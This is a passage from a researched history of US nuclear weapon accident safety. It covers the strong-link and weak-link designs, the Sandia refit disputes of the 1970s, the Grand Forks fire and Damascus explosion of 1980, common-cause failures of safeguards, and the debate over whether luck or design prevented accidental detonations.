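3. **Inoperability.** If a fire becomes hot enough to threaten the strong links, a more fragile part called a weak link fails first. The weapon can't explode without it.

A few years after Goldsboro, Peurifoy proposed switches that would respond to a unique signal instead of a plain 28-volt current, and engineers developing an experimental "super-safe" bomb between 1968 and 1970 built a switch that needed a train of pulses. If the four bombs of 1962 had contained such switches, the steady current from the radar heating circuit should not have armed them. However, to keep the experimental bomb's high explosive from detonating in a crash, the engineers would have had to make the bomb heavier and several inches wider, and Stevens doubted that the Air Force would want it.

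Wolfgang compared a weak link to an ice cream bar and a strong link to a steel combination lock. In a fire, the ice cream melts long before the lock does. Engineers call this the thermal race, and the weak link has to fail first every time. It also has to fail permanently, because a weak link that recovered as it cooled could leave a working weapon with damaged switches.

His simplified example also shows where Walske's two numbers could come from. Suppose a weapon has an ordinary safety switch and two strong links, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of closing when it shouldn't. In normal conditions all three have to fail, and the combined chance is

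1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Suppose a vehicle carrying the weapon crashes and brings down a power line, and the crash destroys the ordinary switch. The two strong links remain, and the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the vehicle also catches fire, neither strong link can be trusted indefinitely, so safety then depends on the weak link.

Engineers use two links, each with a one-in-1,000 requirement, because they can test a component to that level. Wolfgang wrote that verifying one in a million directly is almost impossible because it would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons themselves would need. But multiplying the two figures is valid only if no common cause can defeat both links, and testing each link separately can't establish that. Stevens had objected to a similar multiplication in the one-point safety rules, and he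 and a colleague at Livermore had agreed not to put probabilities on their own safety analyses. The stronger argument for the design is the physical one Stevens had asked for, that engineers can burn the parts and see which fails first.

### The Fowler letter

The new design did not make bombs already in service any safer. Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and by the end of the year had reviewed the stockpile in light of the fire tests. He concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft posed a high safety risk and proposed refitting four bomb models, the B28, B43, B57 and B61-1, with strong and weak links.

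Sandia's senior managers heard the proposal on 1 February 1974. According to Stevens, their reactions ranged from indifference to outright opposition. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued that a refit would suggest that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. Their view prevailed. Peurifoy and his own vice president, Glenn Fowler, then took the plan to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the government's nuclear weapons programme, but he didn't pursue it either.

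In a formal letter to Graves on 15 November 1974, Fowler recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon between 1975 and 1985, and replacing four others with new weapons that would have the modern safety system. In the meantime, he wanted the government to tell the Secretary of Defense about the danger of keeping the old weapons on quick-reaction alert. He also wanted the alert restricted to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

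Some people at the Defense Department called it the Halloween letter because it shocked Donald Cotter, who had succeeded Walske. When Cotter and Graves visited Sandia, Spray showed them parts that had been burned or crushed in tests and real accidents. Both men reportedly became angry. Sandia kept giving the presentation, which became known as the Burned-Board Briefing, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had seen it.

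Stevens thought that most of the official response was delay presented as a need for detailed studies. He was not neutral, since his department had developed the safety system that Fowler wanted to install. But he praised the main study, a review of the whole stockpile that the Military Liaison Committee approved in May 1975. Specialists from the armed services and the laboratories applied a single definition of modern safety, rated how each weapon's hardware would respond to an accident, and ranked the accidents by severity and likelihood.

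### An argument from no detonations

The study's results were hard to act on. Richard Brodie reported in his history of the programme, which the National Security Archive summarised, that for every weapon there were abnormal environments in which the specialists could not predict the threshold for a nuclear detonation. They could not show analytically "how 'unsafe' a weapon was." A B28 in a burning aircraft might have met the one-in-a-million limit comfortably or missed it by a wide margin.

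Taken strictly, this could have meant replacing every weapon in the stockpile. Because no accidental detonation had occurred, senior officials decided instead that it was acceptable to "do more studies" and make gradual improvements as better weapons became available. Brodie knew both sides of the dispute because he had been an Air Force colonel on Cotter's staff during the study and, after retiring, joined Sandia, where he wrote the history.

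The officials had a reasonable case for moving gradually. In thirty years, dozens of serious accidents had produced no nuclear yield, which would have been very unlikely if a typical accident had a high chance of causing one. The study contained no estimate of the danger to weigh against this record, and no way to calculate how much a refit would reduce that danger. The factories also had new weapons to build. Officials could have added that the end of airborne alert had already removed much of the exposure, and that transporting bombs for a refit had its own dangers.

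The record was much weaker as evidence that the old weapons were safe enough. Only about six accidents on the official list had burned complete weapons without a reported detonation of the high explosive. If the chance of a nuclear yield in each of those fires had been one in 100, or 10,000 times the limit, all six would still have ended without a nuclear yield about 94% of the time. Officials therefore couldn't tell from the absence of a detonation whether the weapons met the standard or missed it by a factor of 10,000.

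The fire tests, however, had given them a specific new reason for concern. Nobody had known about the charred insulation during most of the years without a detonation, and those years provided no evidence that it was harmless. The argument for waiting also set no point at which to stop, because each further year without a detonation would make it look slightly stronger until one happened.

This argument was weakest against Fowler's interim proposal to restrict the alert, which would have required no new hardware and no precise estimate of the risk. The restriction would have reduced readiness somewhat, and officials could reasonably have judged that reduction unacceptable, but they had to weigh it against a danger that the record left largely unknown.

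Sandia's specialists considered the official approach too "laissez-faire" and kept pressing for changes. They identified four weapons that needed "time urgent" attention because of the danger of a nuclear detonation: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket. From the autumn of 1977, Brodie worked out a schedule for retiring, refitting or replacing the weapons of greatest concern within the existing capacity of the laboratories and factories.

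In March 1979 the Defense Department accepted the goal of a safer stockpile in principle. It preferred to replace old weapons and would allow refits only if they didn't interfere with the production of new ones. It agreed to two of the proposed refits, asked for more studies of ten other weapon systems and excluded 17. But a replacement might never be built. The B77, a new bomb with the modern safety system, had been cancelled in December 1977 because it cost too much. Livermore blamed the safety system for the cost, although later reviews attributed it to the bomb's many new technologies.

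Only three hardware refits went ahead. The government made other improvements by changing where it deployed weapons and retiring some early. When Brodie finished his history in 1987, he judged that the stockpile had become safer, but the same four weapons still worried him. Around 1990, when a congressional panel under the physicist Sidney Drell was again calling for improvements, only slightly more than half of American nuclear weapons had Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

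## Two accidents in one week: Grand Forks and Damascus, September 1980

Many of the weapons that worried Sandia's engineers were still on alert in September 1980, when two accidents within four days involved thirteen nuclear weapons. On the 15th, an engine caught fire on a loaded bomber at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. On the 19th, a Titan II missile carrying a nine-megaton warhead exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas. Neither accident produced a nuclear yield. The fire at Grand Forks never reached the weapons, but the Damascus warhead went through the missile's explosion.

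### A fire in engine number five

The bomber was a B-52H on ground alert, loaded and fuelled. According to The War Zone, it carried eight Short-Range Attack Missiles (SRAMs), each with a W69 warhead of 170 to 200 kilotons. It also carried four B28 bombs, a type with yields of up to 1.45 megatons. In a war, the crew would have fired the missiles at air defences along the route and dropped the bombs on the main targets.

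At about nine in the evening, engine number five caught fire as the crew started it. Investigators later found that maintenance staff had wrongly reassembled a fuel strainer, which keeps debris out of the engine. Extra fuel poured in, and a full wing tank kept feeding the fire. The six crew members escaped. Firefighters needed about three hours to control the fire, and only a few people had minor injuries or needed treatment for smoke.

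A strong wind, with gusts of up to 35 miles an hour, blew the flames forward of the aircraft and away from the bomb bay. The Seattle Times' *Nearly A Nuclear Disaster* (1991) describes a southwest wind, meaning one from the southwest, while The War Zone has it blowing towards the southwest. One of them has presumably reversed the direction, which affects which towns lay downwind. In both accounts, the wind protected the weapons.

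The outside of the bomb bay did get hot, and its paint bubbled and peeled while fire crews hosed it down, according to *January 27* (2023), a history feature by the North Dakota broadcaster Prairie Public. Calls for advice to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, and to Boeing, which built the aircraft, produced nothing useful. The firefighters therefore deserve some of the credit. The wind was luck, but their hoses were a safeguard that the Air Force had provided for such a fire.

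Air Force and Defense Department officials played down the danger in 1991. They said that firefighters would have taken more drastic measures if the wind had been blowing another way, but they refused to discuss the incident in any detail, so it's hard to judge what those measures could have achieved. A fire at the same base in January 1983 gives some reason to doubt that they would have worked. It destroyed a B-52G that had no nuclear weapons aboard and killed five maintenance workers.

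### Plutonium over two states, or a nuclear explosion

Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, told a Senate subcommittee in a closed hearing in 1988 that if the wind had blown the fire into the bomb bay, the high explosive in the missile warheads "would have detonated". Senator Dennis DeConcini asked whether he knew that through testing, apparently meaning tests of how the explosive behaved in a fire, and Batzel said he did.

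The explosions would have broken the plutonium into microscopic particles and spread it over about 60 square miles of North Dakota and Minnesota. Some 75,000 people lived within 20 miles of the base. Batzel thought the result could be "probably worse than Chernobyl", a phrase that later accounts often repeat, but he limited the comparison to "one respect", which seems to have been the long-lived plutonium that somebody would have had to clean out of the soil. Robert Peurifoy, who had retired from Sandia by 1991, confirmed the outline of the testimony and called the fire "one of the more risky incidents we faced".

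This was a warning about plutonium, and The Seattle Times reported that Batzel did not expect a thermonuclear blast. That does not strictly rule out a small nuclear yield from a warhead's first stage, which the W69's one-point safety would have had to prevent.

Stephen Schwartz saw a greater danger in the four B28 bombs, which Batzel had not mentioned. He wrote on Twitter that prolonged heat could arm a B28 and set off a nuclear explosion by short-circuiting two wires that ran too close to the bomb's casing. The War Zone used an online model to estimate that a full-yield explosion of one B28 at the base might have killed more than 60,000 people immediately or within days.

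Sandia's fire tests make Schwartz's claim plausible, and the B28 was one of the four weapons that Sandia's specialists wanted dealt with urgently. But arming the bomb would not have been enough to explode it, and nobody could say how likely the whole sequence was. The evidence that a plutonium accident could have happened is much stronger, since that needed only a hot enough fire in the bomb bay and explosive known to detonate in such a fire.

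### Ten more years on alert

Stevens wrote that Sandia's engineers used the two accidents that autumn to press for a safer stockpile, and that Peurifoy briefed the Air Force's inspector general, Howard Leaf, in January 1981. Leaf's interest led to changes in firefighting at bomber bases and in how crews on alert started B-52 engines. Both measures addressed the fire hazard, but neither made the weapons better able to withstand a fire.

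Leaf also asked a consultant, Harold Smith, whether Sandia was right that old weapons behaved unpredictably in accidents. Smith answered that their behaviour was highly predictable because short circuits to ground would stop them from working. Sandia's fire tests had already undermined that assumption, and Stevens called Smith's view "incredibly naïve".

The W69 stayed on the bombers, although safety specialists had been raising concerns about it since 1974 because it was designed to fairly loose safety requirements and lacked newer protection against fire and explosion. Tests had also raised doubts about how the missile's rocket motor would behave in a fire.

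In early 1988 Peurifoy tried to bring the matter before the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinated stockpile decisions between the Defense and Energy Departments, but received no reply. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, then raised it with the Under Secretary of Energy, who agreed the concern was serious. Officials in the two departments exchanged letters that Stevens considered evasive. Shortly before leaving in the spring of 1989, Welber signed another letter of concern. He had softened the wording and addressed it to a less senior official to preserve good relations, but the official did not answer.

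A visit to Sandia by Senator John Glenn in April 1989 finally helped. He was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague and spent half a day at the laboratory, where Peurifoy briefed him. Glenn was about to meet the new Energy Secretary, James Watkins, and said he would take up the issue. Later that year a new committee under the council commissioned a safety study of the missile.

Robert Barker, the Defense Department official who wrote the study's terms, insisted that the study estimate probabilities. The Energy Department had long said this was impossible. Its representative on an earlier safety group had concluded without such estimates that the missile did not meet the standards.

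In May 1990 the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missiles on alert, although the directors of all three weapons laboratories had told Congress they were concerned. In June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles off the alert bombers as a temporary measure. The study appeared in July, and its numbers supported the earlier opinion that the missile's nuclear safety was inadequate. Cheney made the removal permanent in December.

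Stevens was a paid consultant to one side of this dispute, and he acknowledged that others might interpret the events differently. The study's outcome is still striking, because the Defense Department had chosen the method and the method favoured the other side.

B-52s began carrying the missile in 1972. By 1990 it had gone eighteen years without an accidental detonation, even during the Grand Forks fire, but the two departments concluded that it was not safe enough to keep on alert bombers in peacetime. If the fire had reached the bomb bay, the government would probably have withdrawn the missile ten years earlier.

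### A dropped socket at Damascus

The Titan II was a liquid-fuelled missile kept in an underground silo. The one near Damascus had already been in an accident in January 1978, when a leak of oxidizer, the chemical that burns with the fuel, sent a 3,000-foot-long cloud of toxic vapour across a highway. Four people suffered ill effects.

At about 6:30 p.m. on 18 September 1980, an airman doing maintenance dropped the socket from a wrench. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*, the socket fell about 80 feet, struck the missile and pierced its first-stage fuel tank. By 9 p.m. the Air Force had pulled its people out of the complex, and about an hour later its security police began evacuating nearby residents.

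Early the next morning two airmen, Rex Hukle and Greg Devlin, cut through a fence and broke open a steel door with a crowbar, but could not get past the inner blast doors. David Livingston and Jeff Kennedy then went in to measure the fuel vapour and got a maximum reading. At about three o'clock they came back up to wait for instructions, and the missile exploded as they sat down at the edge of the entrance.

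The blast threw the silo's 740-ton door 200 feet into the air, and the door came down some 600 feet away. The blast also threw Kennedy 150 feet and broke his leg. Livingston died of his injuries that day, and 21 people were hurt in the explosion or the rescue. The W53 warhead landed about 100 feet from the complex's entry gate and released no radioactive material.

Sandia sent Peurifoy, who had spent years arguing for a refit of old weapons, to the site where one of them lay outside its silo. He went because Stevens had recommended that summer sending a director of weapon development to serious accidents instead of the staff member who normally supported the safety groups.

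### What the explosion tested

The *Encyclopedia of Arkansas* credits the warhead's safety features with preventing any loss of radioactive material. Michael Krepon was more puzzled, writing that "Somehow, its safety features worked" in *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), an essay on whether luck can explain so many escapes. Neither account identifies the features, and the accident did not test them all equally.

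The Damascus accident put the most obvious strain on the warhead's high explosive. The missile blew up beneath the warhead and threw it out of the silo onto the ground. The explosive evidently did not detonate, since that would have destroyed the warhead. This is good evidence that the W53's explosive could survive a severe shock and a hard landing, at least once. Because the explosive did not detonate, the accident did not test one-point safety.

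The evidence about the electrical safeguards is less clear. The switches may have stayed open against live current, or the blast may have cut the power before it reached them, as the fall did at Ellsworth in 1964. No public report on the Damascus warhead appears to be as detailed as Bickelman's on the Goldsboro bombs.

Some of what Sandia learned may still be secret. Stevens wrote two versions of his history and said the classified one has more detail, including the outcomes of "certain contentious but classified events". He did not say whether Damascus was among them.

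This warhead, the W53, was the missile version of the B53 bomb. The stockpile reviews of the 1970s had put the B53 on the same urgent list as the B28, but not the W53. The bomb's rating can't simply be transferred to the warhead, because the two face different accidents and have different arming equipment.

The warhead's survival does not show that the reviewers were wrong about the family either. A weapon with unpredictable electrical hardware can survive many accidents before it fails in one, and Sandia's tests had identified fire as a particular danger. The W53 may have withstood the blast by design but escaped a long fire among the missile's burning remains because the explosion happened to throw it clear of the silo.

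### Tested safeguards and spared ones

An accident tests a safeguard only when it exposes the safeguard to the conditions it was designed to withstand. Without that exposure, the outcome would have been good even if the safeguard had been badly made.

Suppose one engineer thinks a W69 warhead in a burning bomb bay has a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear yield, and another thinks the chance is one in a million. Both would predict no nuclear yield from a fire that stays outside the bomb bay, as the one at Grand Forks did, so the outcome there gives them no reason to change their minds. At Damascus, the warhead did not detonate when the missile exploded. This is some evidence against a risk as high as one in two, but almost none against a risk of one in 100, since a warhead with that risk would not detonate in 99 out of 100 such explosions.

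Grand Forks is more informative about the dangers of ground alert. One badly assembled strainer started a three-hour fire beside twelve nuclear weapons, and a second bomber burned out at the same base less than three years later. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a 2015 fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that only one or two things went wrong in most known incidents, so many were not very dangerous in themselves. That is sensible as a general rule but understates the danger at Grand Forks. Very little had gone wrong there apart from the strainer, yet a change of wind could have exposed the weapons' safeguards to a fire that some of them could not be relied on to survive.

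Only the Damascus warhead was exposed to the hazard, because the wind and the fire crews kept the fire at Grand Forks away from the twelve weapons there. Writers who collect near misses often group the two accidents together as cases in which weapons could have exploded and did not. A count by weapons would even give Grand Forks twelve times the weight of Damascus. Using that count to judge the safeguards would wrongly credit them with twelve successes.

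The Defense Department's list of 32 accidents includes Damascus but omits Grand Forks. Stevens mentions a "significant incident" that autumn involving two types of air-delivered weapon, which was almost certainly the Grand Forks fire. Officials could have counted the fire as an accident because of the hazard to the public, but it met none of the other criteria, because no weapon had burned, leaked or exploded. If the wind had carried the flames into the bomb bay and even one missile had burned, Grand Forks would have been on the list.

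## Which safeguards failed, which held, and what was luck

Other accidents besides Grand Forks also tested fewer safeguards than they seemed to. The table sorts the main cases by which safeguards the weapons had, which of those faced the hazard they were meant to stop, and how those performed. A safeguard counts as failed if it stopped being a barrier to a nuclear yield, even if it operated as designed.

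| Case | Safeguards present | Tested | Failed | Held | What the outcome depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirtland, 1957 | Bomb rack; core outside the bomb | Both | Rack | Separate core | Nobody had put the core in the bomb |
| Mars Bluff, 1958 | Bomb rack; core left off the aircraft | Both | Rack | Separate core | The safeguard itself |
| Goldsboro, Bomb 1, 1961 | Safing pins, pressure switch, timer, arm/safe switch | All | Pins, pressure switch, timer | Arm/safe switch | No stray voltage turned the switch |
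| Goldsboro, Bomb 2, 1961 | Same | All | Pins | Arm/safe switch | No stray voltage turned the switch, and the bomb landed before its timer finished |
| Four Mark 28 bombs, 1962 | Cockpit control, ready/safe switches, later arming steps | Control and switches | All four switches, with the control bypassed | None of those tested | No aircraft dropped the bombs while they were armed |
| Ellsworth, 1964 | Devices that sense a real launch | Barely | None known | The devices stayed open | The fall tore off the batteries |
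| Palomares, 1966 (two bombs) | Electrical safeguards, one-point safety | Both | None known | Both | Possibly, where the detonation began |
| Thule, 1968 (four bombs) | Same | Electrical safeguards; one-point safety in any bomb that detonated | None known | Both, as far as tested | Same as at Palomares |
| Grand Forks, 1980 | Fire crews, the weapons' own safeguards | Fire crews | None | Fire crews, helped by the wind | The direction of the wind |
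| Damascus, 1980 | Shock-resistant high explosive, electrical safeguards, one-point safety | High explosive; electrical safeguards uncertain | None known | High explosive | Possibly, where the blast threw the warhead |

The safeguards with the best results depended on the nuclear material itself. A crash can't put a core into a bomb flown without one, and it can't easily make a one-point-safe design unsafe. Barriers that depended on keeping electricity out of the wrong circuits did worse. Ready/safe switches stayed open in both Goldsboro bombs but closed in all four Mark 28s.

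The last column separates engineering from luck. At Mars Bluff, only the missing core prevented a nuclear yield. At Grand Forks, the weapons escaped the fire partly by luck, because the wind blew it away from them. Goldsboro involved both engineering and luck. The arm/safe switch worked, but engineers had done nothing to ensure that an aircraft breaking apart wouldn't supply the 28 volts needed to close it.

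### What "three of four failed" leaves out

Tallies of the safeguards that failed at Goldsboro, such as three of four or five of six, differ partly because writers mean different things by "failed". In her chapter in Ahn and colleagues, Elise Rowan wrote that one of the four safety switches broke in the crash and that the break-up of the aircraft incapacitated two more, which suggests damaged hardware. Richard Brodie's 1987 safety review for Sandia, which Wellerstein quotes, instead describes a mechanism that was working. Once the generator was armed and the bomb was falling, Brodie wrote, the remaining steps "all followed as a natural consequence".

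Sturdier devices would not have made the bomb safer, because the originals didn't break. They operated normally, and sturdier ones would have done the same.

It is more useful to count how many separate things still had to go wrong, which depended on the danger the bomb faced. When the B-52 was flying normally, the aircraft had to break up and a stray voltage had to reach the arming line. Once the break-up began, only the stray voltage was still needed. A confused crew member trying to drop a bomb would have had to get through at least the 19 checklist steps that Michael Maggelet listed.

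Even a correct count of the safeguards that failed doesn't give the probability of a detonation. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* raises the same difficulty with an incident from the Cuban missile crisis. Valentin Savitsky, the captain of a Soviet submarine, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and only one of the three top officers aboard, Vasili Arkhipov, reportedly argued against it at first. That could mean that the chance of a launch was one in three, or two in three, or very low because Arkhipov usually won such arguments. For Goldsboro, we don't know how often a bomber that breaks apart would send 28 volts down the wrong wire.

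### How one accident defeats several safeguards

The pins, timer and pressure switch gave so little protection at Goldsboro because a B-52 that breaks up in the air is likely to release its bombs in "a near normal fashion", according to Parker Jones of Sandia (quoted in The Commercial Dispatch, *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961*, 2013).

In October 1961, nine months after the crash, the laboratories issued a joint statement on weapon safety, which Stevens reproduces in part. It called for several components between a weapon's energy sources and its detonators, each responding to "different and independent conditions". The devices in the Mark 39 responded to a sideways pull, a change in air pressure and the passage of time. These conditions were different, but in a break-up they weren't independent, because one event produced them all.

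Another principle in the same statement was to make arming depend on conditions that tend to occur only in normal delivery. That works well on the ground, where nothing resembles a long fall from an aircraft, but not in a mid-air accident. Stevens wrote that weapon designers took another six years to fully appreciate the danger from accidents.

A made-up example shows how far wrong the arithmetic can go. Suppose a bomb has four safeguards, and each fails on one flight in 1,000. Multiplying the four figures gives

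1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,000,

or one in a trillion. Now suppose that one flight in 10,000 ends in a break-up, that a break-up always defeats three of the safeguards, and that it closes the fourth, the arm/safe switch, one time in 100. The chance that all four fail on a flight is then at least

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

The true risk is a million times higher than first calculated, even though every figure used could be correct. Break-ups would cause only a tenth of the failures of the pins, timer and pressure switch, so an engineer who studied each device separately might never notice that a break-up can make them fail together.

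Adding more safeguards of the same kind would not help. A fifth device that responded to falling would reduce the risk calculated by multiplying the failure rates to one in a quadrillion, but the real risk would stay at about one in a million because the break-up would defeat that device too. A device that failed in only one break-up in 1,000, for reasons unrelated to the arm/safe switch, would reduce the risk from break-ups to one in a billion.

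The strong links in Sandia's modern safety system apply this lesson. Sandia engineers Plummer and Greenwood explained in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (1998) that a weapon usually has two strong links with different mechanisms, so that one fault is less likely to defeat both. Each link needs its own pattern of signals, often 24 in a row, and most links lock if they receive a wrong signal.

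The early versions still had weaknesses. The capacitor that served as the weak link was not always close to the strong links, so a fire with a local hot spot could damage a strong link before the capacitor had permanently failed. The detonator cables also had to leave the protected area around the firing circuit, and engineers could imagine accidents in which current reached them outside it. For some later weapons, the Livermore laboratory added a strong link at the detonators, which kept a small explosive pellet out of line until the correct signal moved it into place. Ideally each strong link would also have its own weak link, but some weapons don't have room.

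Small overlaps like this matter a lot when the target is one in a million. Two links that each fail in one accident in 1,000 just meet that target if their failures are unrelated. But if one in every 100 of those failures has a cause that defeats both links, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in a million. According to Rowan, the Defense Department warned in its safety manual in 2014 that credible combinations of accident conditions, such as a crush followed by a fire, "may not have been tested extensively for their combined effects".

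### The argument for luck

The strongest case for luck is that the outcome sometimes depended on circumstances nobody controlled, and that the organisations in charge were badly placed to notice. This argument doesn't assume the engineers were careless.

*A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, summarises Eric Schlosser's view that the lack of a detonation should cause alarm about the systems, not confidence in them. Michael Krepon, who wrote about nuclear policy for decades, went further in *Ghosts in the Machine* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013), where he could explain the escapes only by "divine intervention and plain dumb luck".

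Scott Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* offers an explanation of why organisations don't reliably remove such dangers. It compares two theories. High reliability theory holds that good design and management can make very hazardous technology extremely safe, for instance through backup systems, constant training and learning from mistakes. Normal accidents theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and that are also "tightly coupled", meaning there is little slack between one failure and the next. Sagan found that the American nuclear system fitted the second theory better.

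Several of his points fit the accidents described here:

- **Backup systems can interact.** The four Mark 28 bombs had four switches but one junction box, so a single loose nut armed them all.
- **Safety competes with other goals.** According to Borrie, the United States kept its ageing Titan missiles longer than was safe because it wanted to use them as bargaining chips in arms talks with the Soviet Union.
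- **Poor reporting prevents learning.** Sandia's leading safety engineers went for decades without seeing the military's list of about 1,000 accidents and incidents.

Sagan concluded that people who expect nuclear weapons to stay safe indefinitely should have to prove it rather than "simply refer back to a perfect safety record that never really existed".

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas worked on a related study, *Too Close for Comfort*, which Chatham House published in 2014. It lists 13 episodes between 1962 and 2002 in which countries came close to using nuclear weapons. Borrie used it to argue that in many cases the last barrier was a person who distrusted the system. Officials who credit the system for those outcomes will trust it more than they should. The study is only indirect evidence about accidents to weapons, because its cases are false alarms and crises in which somebody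 might have ordered a launch. An officer can decide not to believe an alarm, but nobody could intervene once the Goldsboro bombs were falling.

Normal accidents theory also says that accidents are inevitable but gives no time limit, so no number of safe years can count against it. It explains the common-cause failures well but doesn't predict which safeguards will hold. Los Alamos found and fixed the one-point safety problem years before Palomares, which is the kind of learning that high reliability theory predicts.

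### The argument for design

Supporters of the design explanation point out that engineers built in the surviving barriers on purpose. Many entries on the longer list compiled by Maggelet and Oskins involve bombs dropped without anyone starting the arming sequence. The two men also argue that weapons lost at sea can't cause a nuclear explosion, because salt water destroys the nuclear components.

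Sandia's engineers base their case mainly on what changed after the accidents. Plummer and Greenwood saw a "fatal flaw" in the earlier safety analyses, which relied on untested assumptions about damaged parts. Tests of strong and weak links are a much better basis for confidence than a long run without an accidental detonation, because engineers can expose the parts to accident conditions.

Kurtz, the academic director of the Air Force Nuclear College, made a broader defence in *Not Your Grandfather’s Nukes*, published in the Air Force's safety magazine. He objected to critics who use accidents with obsolete bombs to argue that today's weapons are unsafe. He is right that Goldsboro is poor evidence about a weapon with strong links. He also wrote to defend nuclear deterrence, and urged people in the nuclear forces to advocate for it.

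Kurtz, however, wrote that one of the Goldsboro weapons "narrowly avoided creating a mushroom cloud". Plummer and Greenwood criticised the old safety analyses, and Jones thought the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert. Of these defenders of design, only Maggelet denies that Goldsboro came close. The others mostly agree with Schlosser about the early sealed-pit bombs but disagree with him about what followed.

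### Whether the two explanations conflict

Both descriptions of Goldsboro in Sandia's staff film are true: the bomb worked as designed, and all but one switch operated.

The two interpretations conflict over what to do with the other Mark 39s. The Air Force could have left them on alert if working as designed meant that the design was good enough, but it needed to change the design quickly if the bomb had depended on wires not touching. It took the unmodified bombs off duty, acting as if the safety margin had been too small.

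A reasonable way to judge the other accidents is to ask whether different details would have changed the outcome. If the bombs at Palomares had landed a few yards away, their explosive might have detonated at different points, but the 1960 experiments give good reason to think there would still have been no nuclear yield. Nobody could be as confident about Grand Forks if the wind had turned, or about Goldsboro if 28 volts had reached the arming line.

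Design therefore deserves most of the credit for preventing a nuclear detonation when the core was absent or one-point safety was the last barrier. When early sealed-pit bombs depended on their electrical safeguards, luck also played a large part. Exactly how large is unknowable because nobody measured how often a crash or fire would have closed the remaining switch.

### The record since 1980

The explosion at Damascus is still the most recent accident on the Defense Department's list. Kurtz treats the absence of broken arrows since the end of the Cold War as evidence that modern warheads are safe. That absence is probably real, but it needs some qualification.

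According to Maggelet and Oskins, the department last updated its list in 1980, so it couldn't include later accidents. Their own list has one, a tritium leak in May 1989 at Pantex, the weapon assembly plant in Texas. It was nothing like a bomber crash, and it happened before the period Kurtz had in mind. Bennett adds that accidents may appear to have become rarer only because the government has declassified more of the old ones. Secrecy could plausibly explain why minor incidents are missing from the record, but it is much less likely to explain the absence of crashes like Palomares, which killed crew members and contaminated land.

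Bennett mentions two possible reasons for the decline: the United States kept fewer bombers on alert, and it modernised its weapons. Modernisation can explain very little of the decline, because a strong link inside a bomb doesn't stop the aircraft from crashing. At most, newer explosives that are harder to set off can make an accident less severe.

Around 1990 nearly half of American nuclear weapons still lacked the modern safety system. In 1998 Plummer and Greenwood reported that the oldest weapons in the stockpile had no strong links that needed a unique signal, and that engineers were struggling to fit such links into them. Yet these older weapons also had no official broken arrows after 1980. If the new switches had caused the decline in accidents, the weapons without them should have kept having accidents.

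Reduced exposure explains this much better, and exposure kept falling after airborne alert ended. The United States took its most worrying missiles off the alert bombers, retired the Titan II and reduced its stockpile under arms treaties. By 2014, according to Borrie, the United States and Russia each had about 1,640 strategic warheads deployed. That figure excludes weapons in storage, but it is far below the roughly 10,000 weapons Carl Walske had in mind when he set the American safety standard in 1968.

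Better design reduces a different part of the risk, the chance that an accident leads to a nuclear yield. The evidence that it has done so is strong but comes from laboratories. There have been no official accidents since Damascus, so there has been no publicly known crash or fuel fire in which a strong link had to protect a complete weapon. The clean record since 1980 therefore mostly reflects weapons staying out of accidents, and is little evidence of how they would perform in one.

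A modern safeguard also protects a weapon only if people leave it in use. Stevens described how the Air Force put the B61-5 bomb on alert in Europe with ageing F-4 fighters. The bomb had modern strong links, but the fighters had no equipment for sending the unique signal in flight, so the Air Force had loading crews bypass one of the links with a switch on the bomb's case. The bombs then stood on peacetime alert with one of their two main protections against a nuclear detonation switched off. Stevens had wanted the crews to send the signal later, when they entered the code that unlocked the bomb for use. A count of weapons with modern safety would correctly have included the B61-5s but overstated how well protected the alert bombs were.

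Brodie's career at Sandia gave him reason to value better design, but he thought it had limits. He wrote that as long as the country kept assembled weapons on combat-ready systems, it could not claim "in an absolute sense, that we take every action" to keep them safe. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he concluded that an assembled weapon always has some chance of detonating by accident. Taking weapons off aircraft reduces this danger, which switches cannot eliminate.

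### Six missiles from Minot to Barksdale

Keeping weapons out of accidents depends on knowing where the weapons are. In 2007 Air Force crews at Minot, North Dakota, mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Rowan reported that crews at both bases broke the rules throughout the operation. For 36 hours nobody guarded the weapons or accounted for them.

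The flight tested the procedures for storing, checking, loading and guarding nuclear weapons, and those failed repeatedly. It didn't test the electrical safeguards or the warheads' one-point safety, because the bomber didn't crash. Firefighters at Grand Forks had known what was in the bomb bay, but Rowan pointed out that these airmen would not have known to start the emergency procedures for a nuclear accident if the bomber had crashed or caught fire.

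One mistaken belief can defeat several checks in a row, just as the break-up defeated one safeguard after another at Goldsboro. Crews who believe that a missile carries no nuclear warhead all have the same reason to check it carelessly. If there were four checks, and each had an independent 1-in-100 chance of missing a live warhead, the chance of all four missing it would be one in 100 million, but a shared belief makes that chance higher.

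Published estimates of human error don't always allow for this. Rowan cites an example in which Niles Welch put the chance that a trained Navy operator would press a power button too early at one in a million, without offering evidence. She also reports that official American assessments include human error while the laboratories build, test and inspect weapons, but may not include it once the military deploys them. The mistakes at Minot and Barksdale happened at that later stage.

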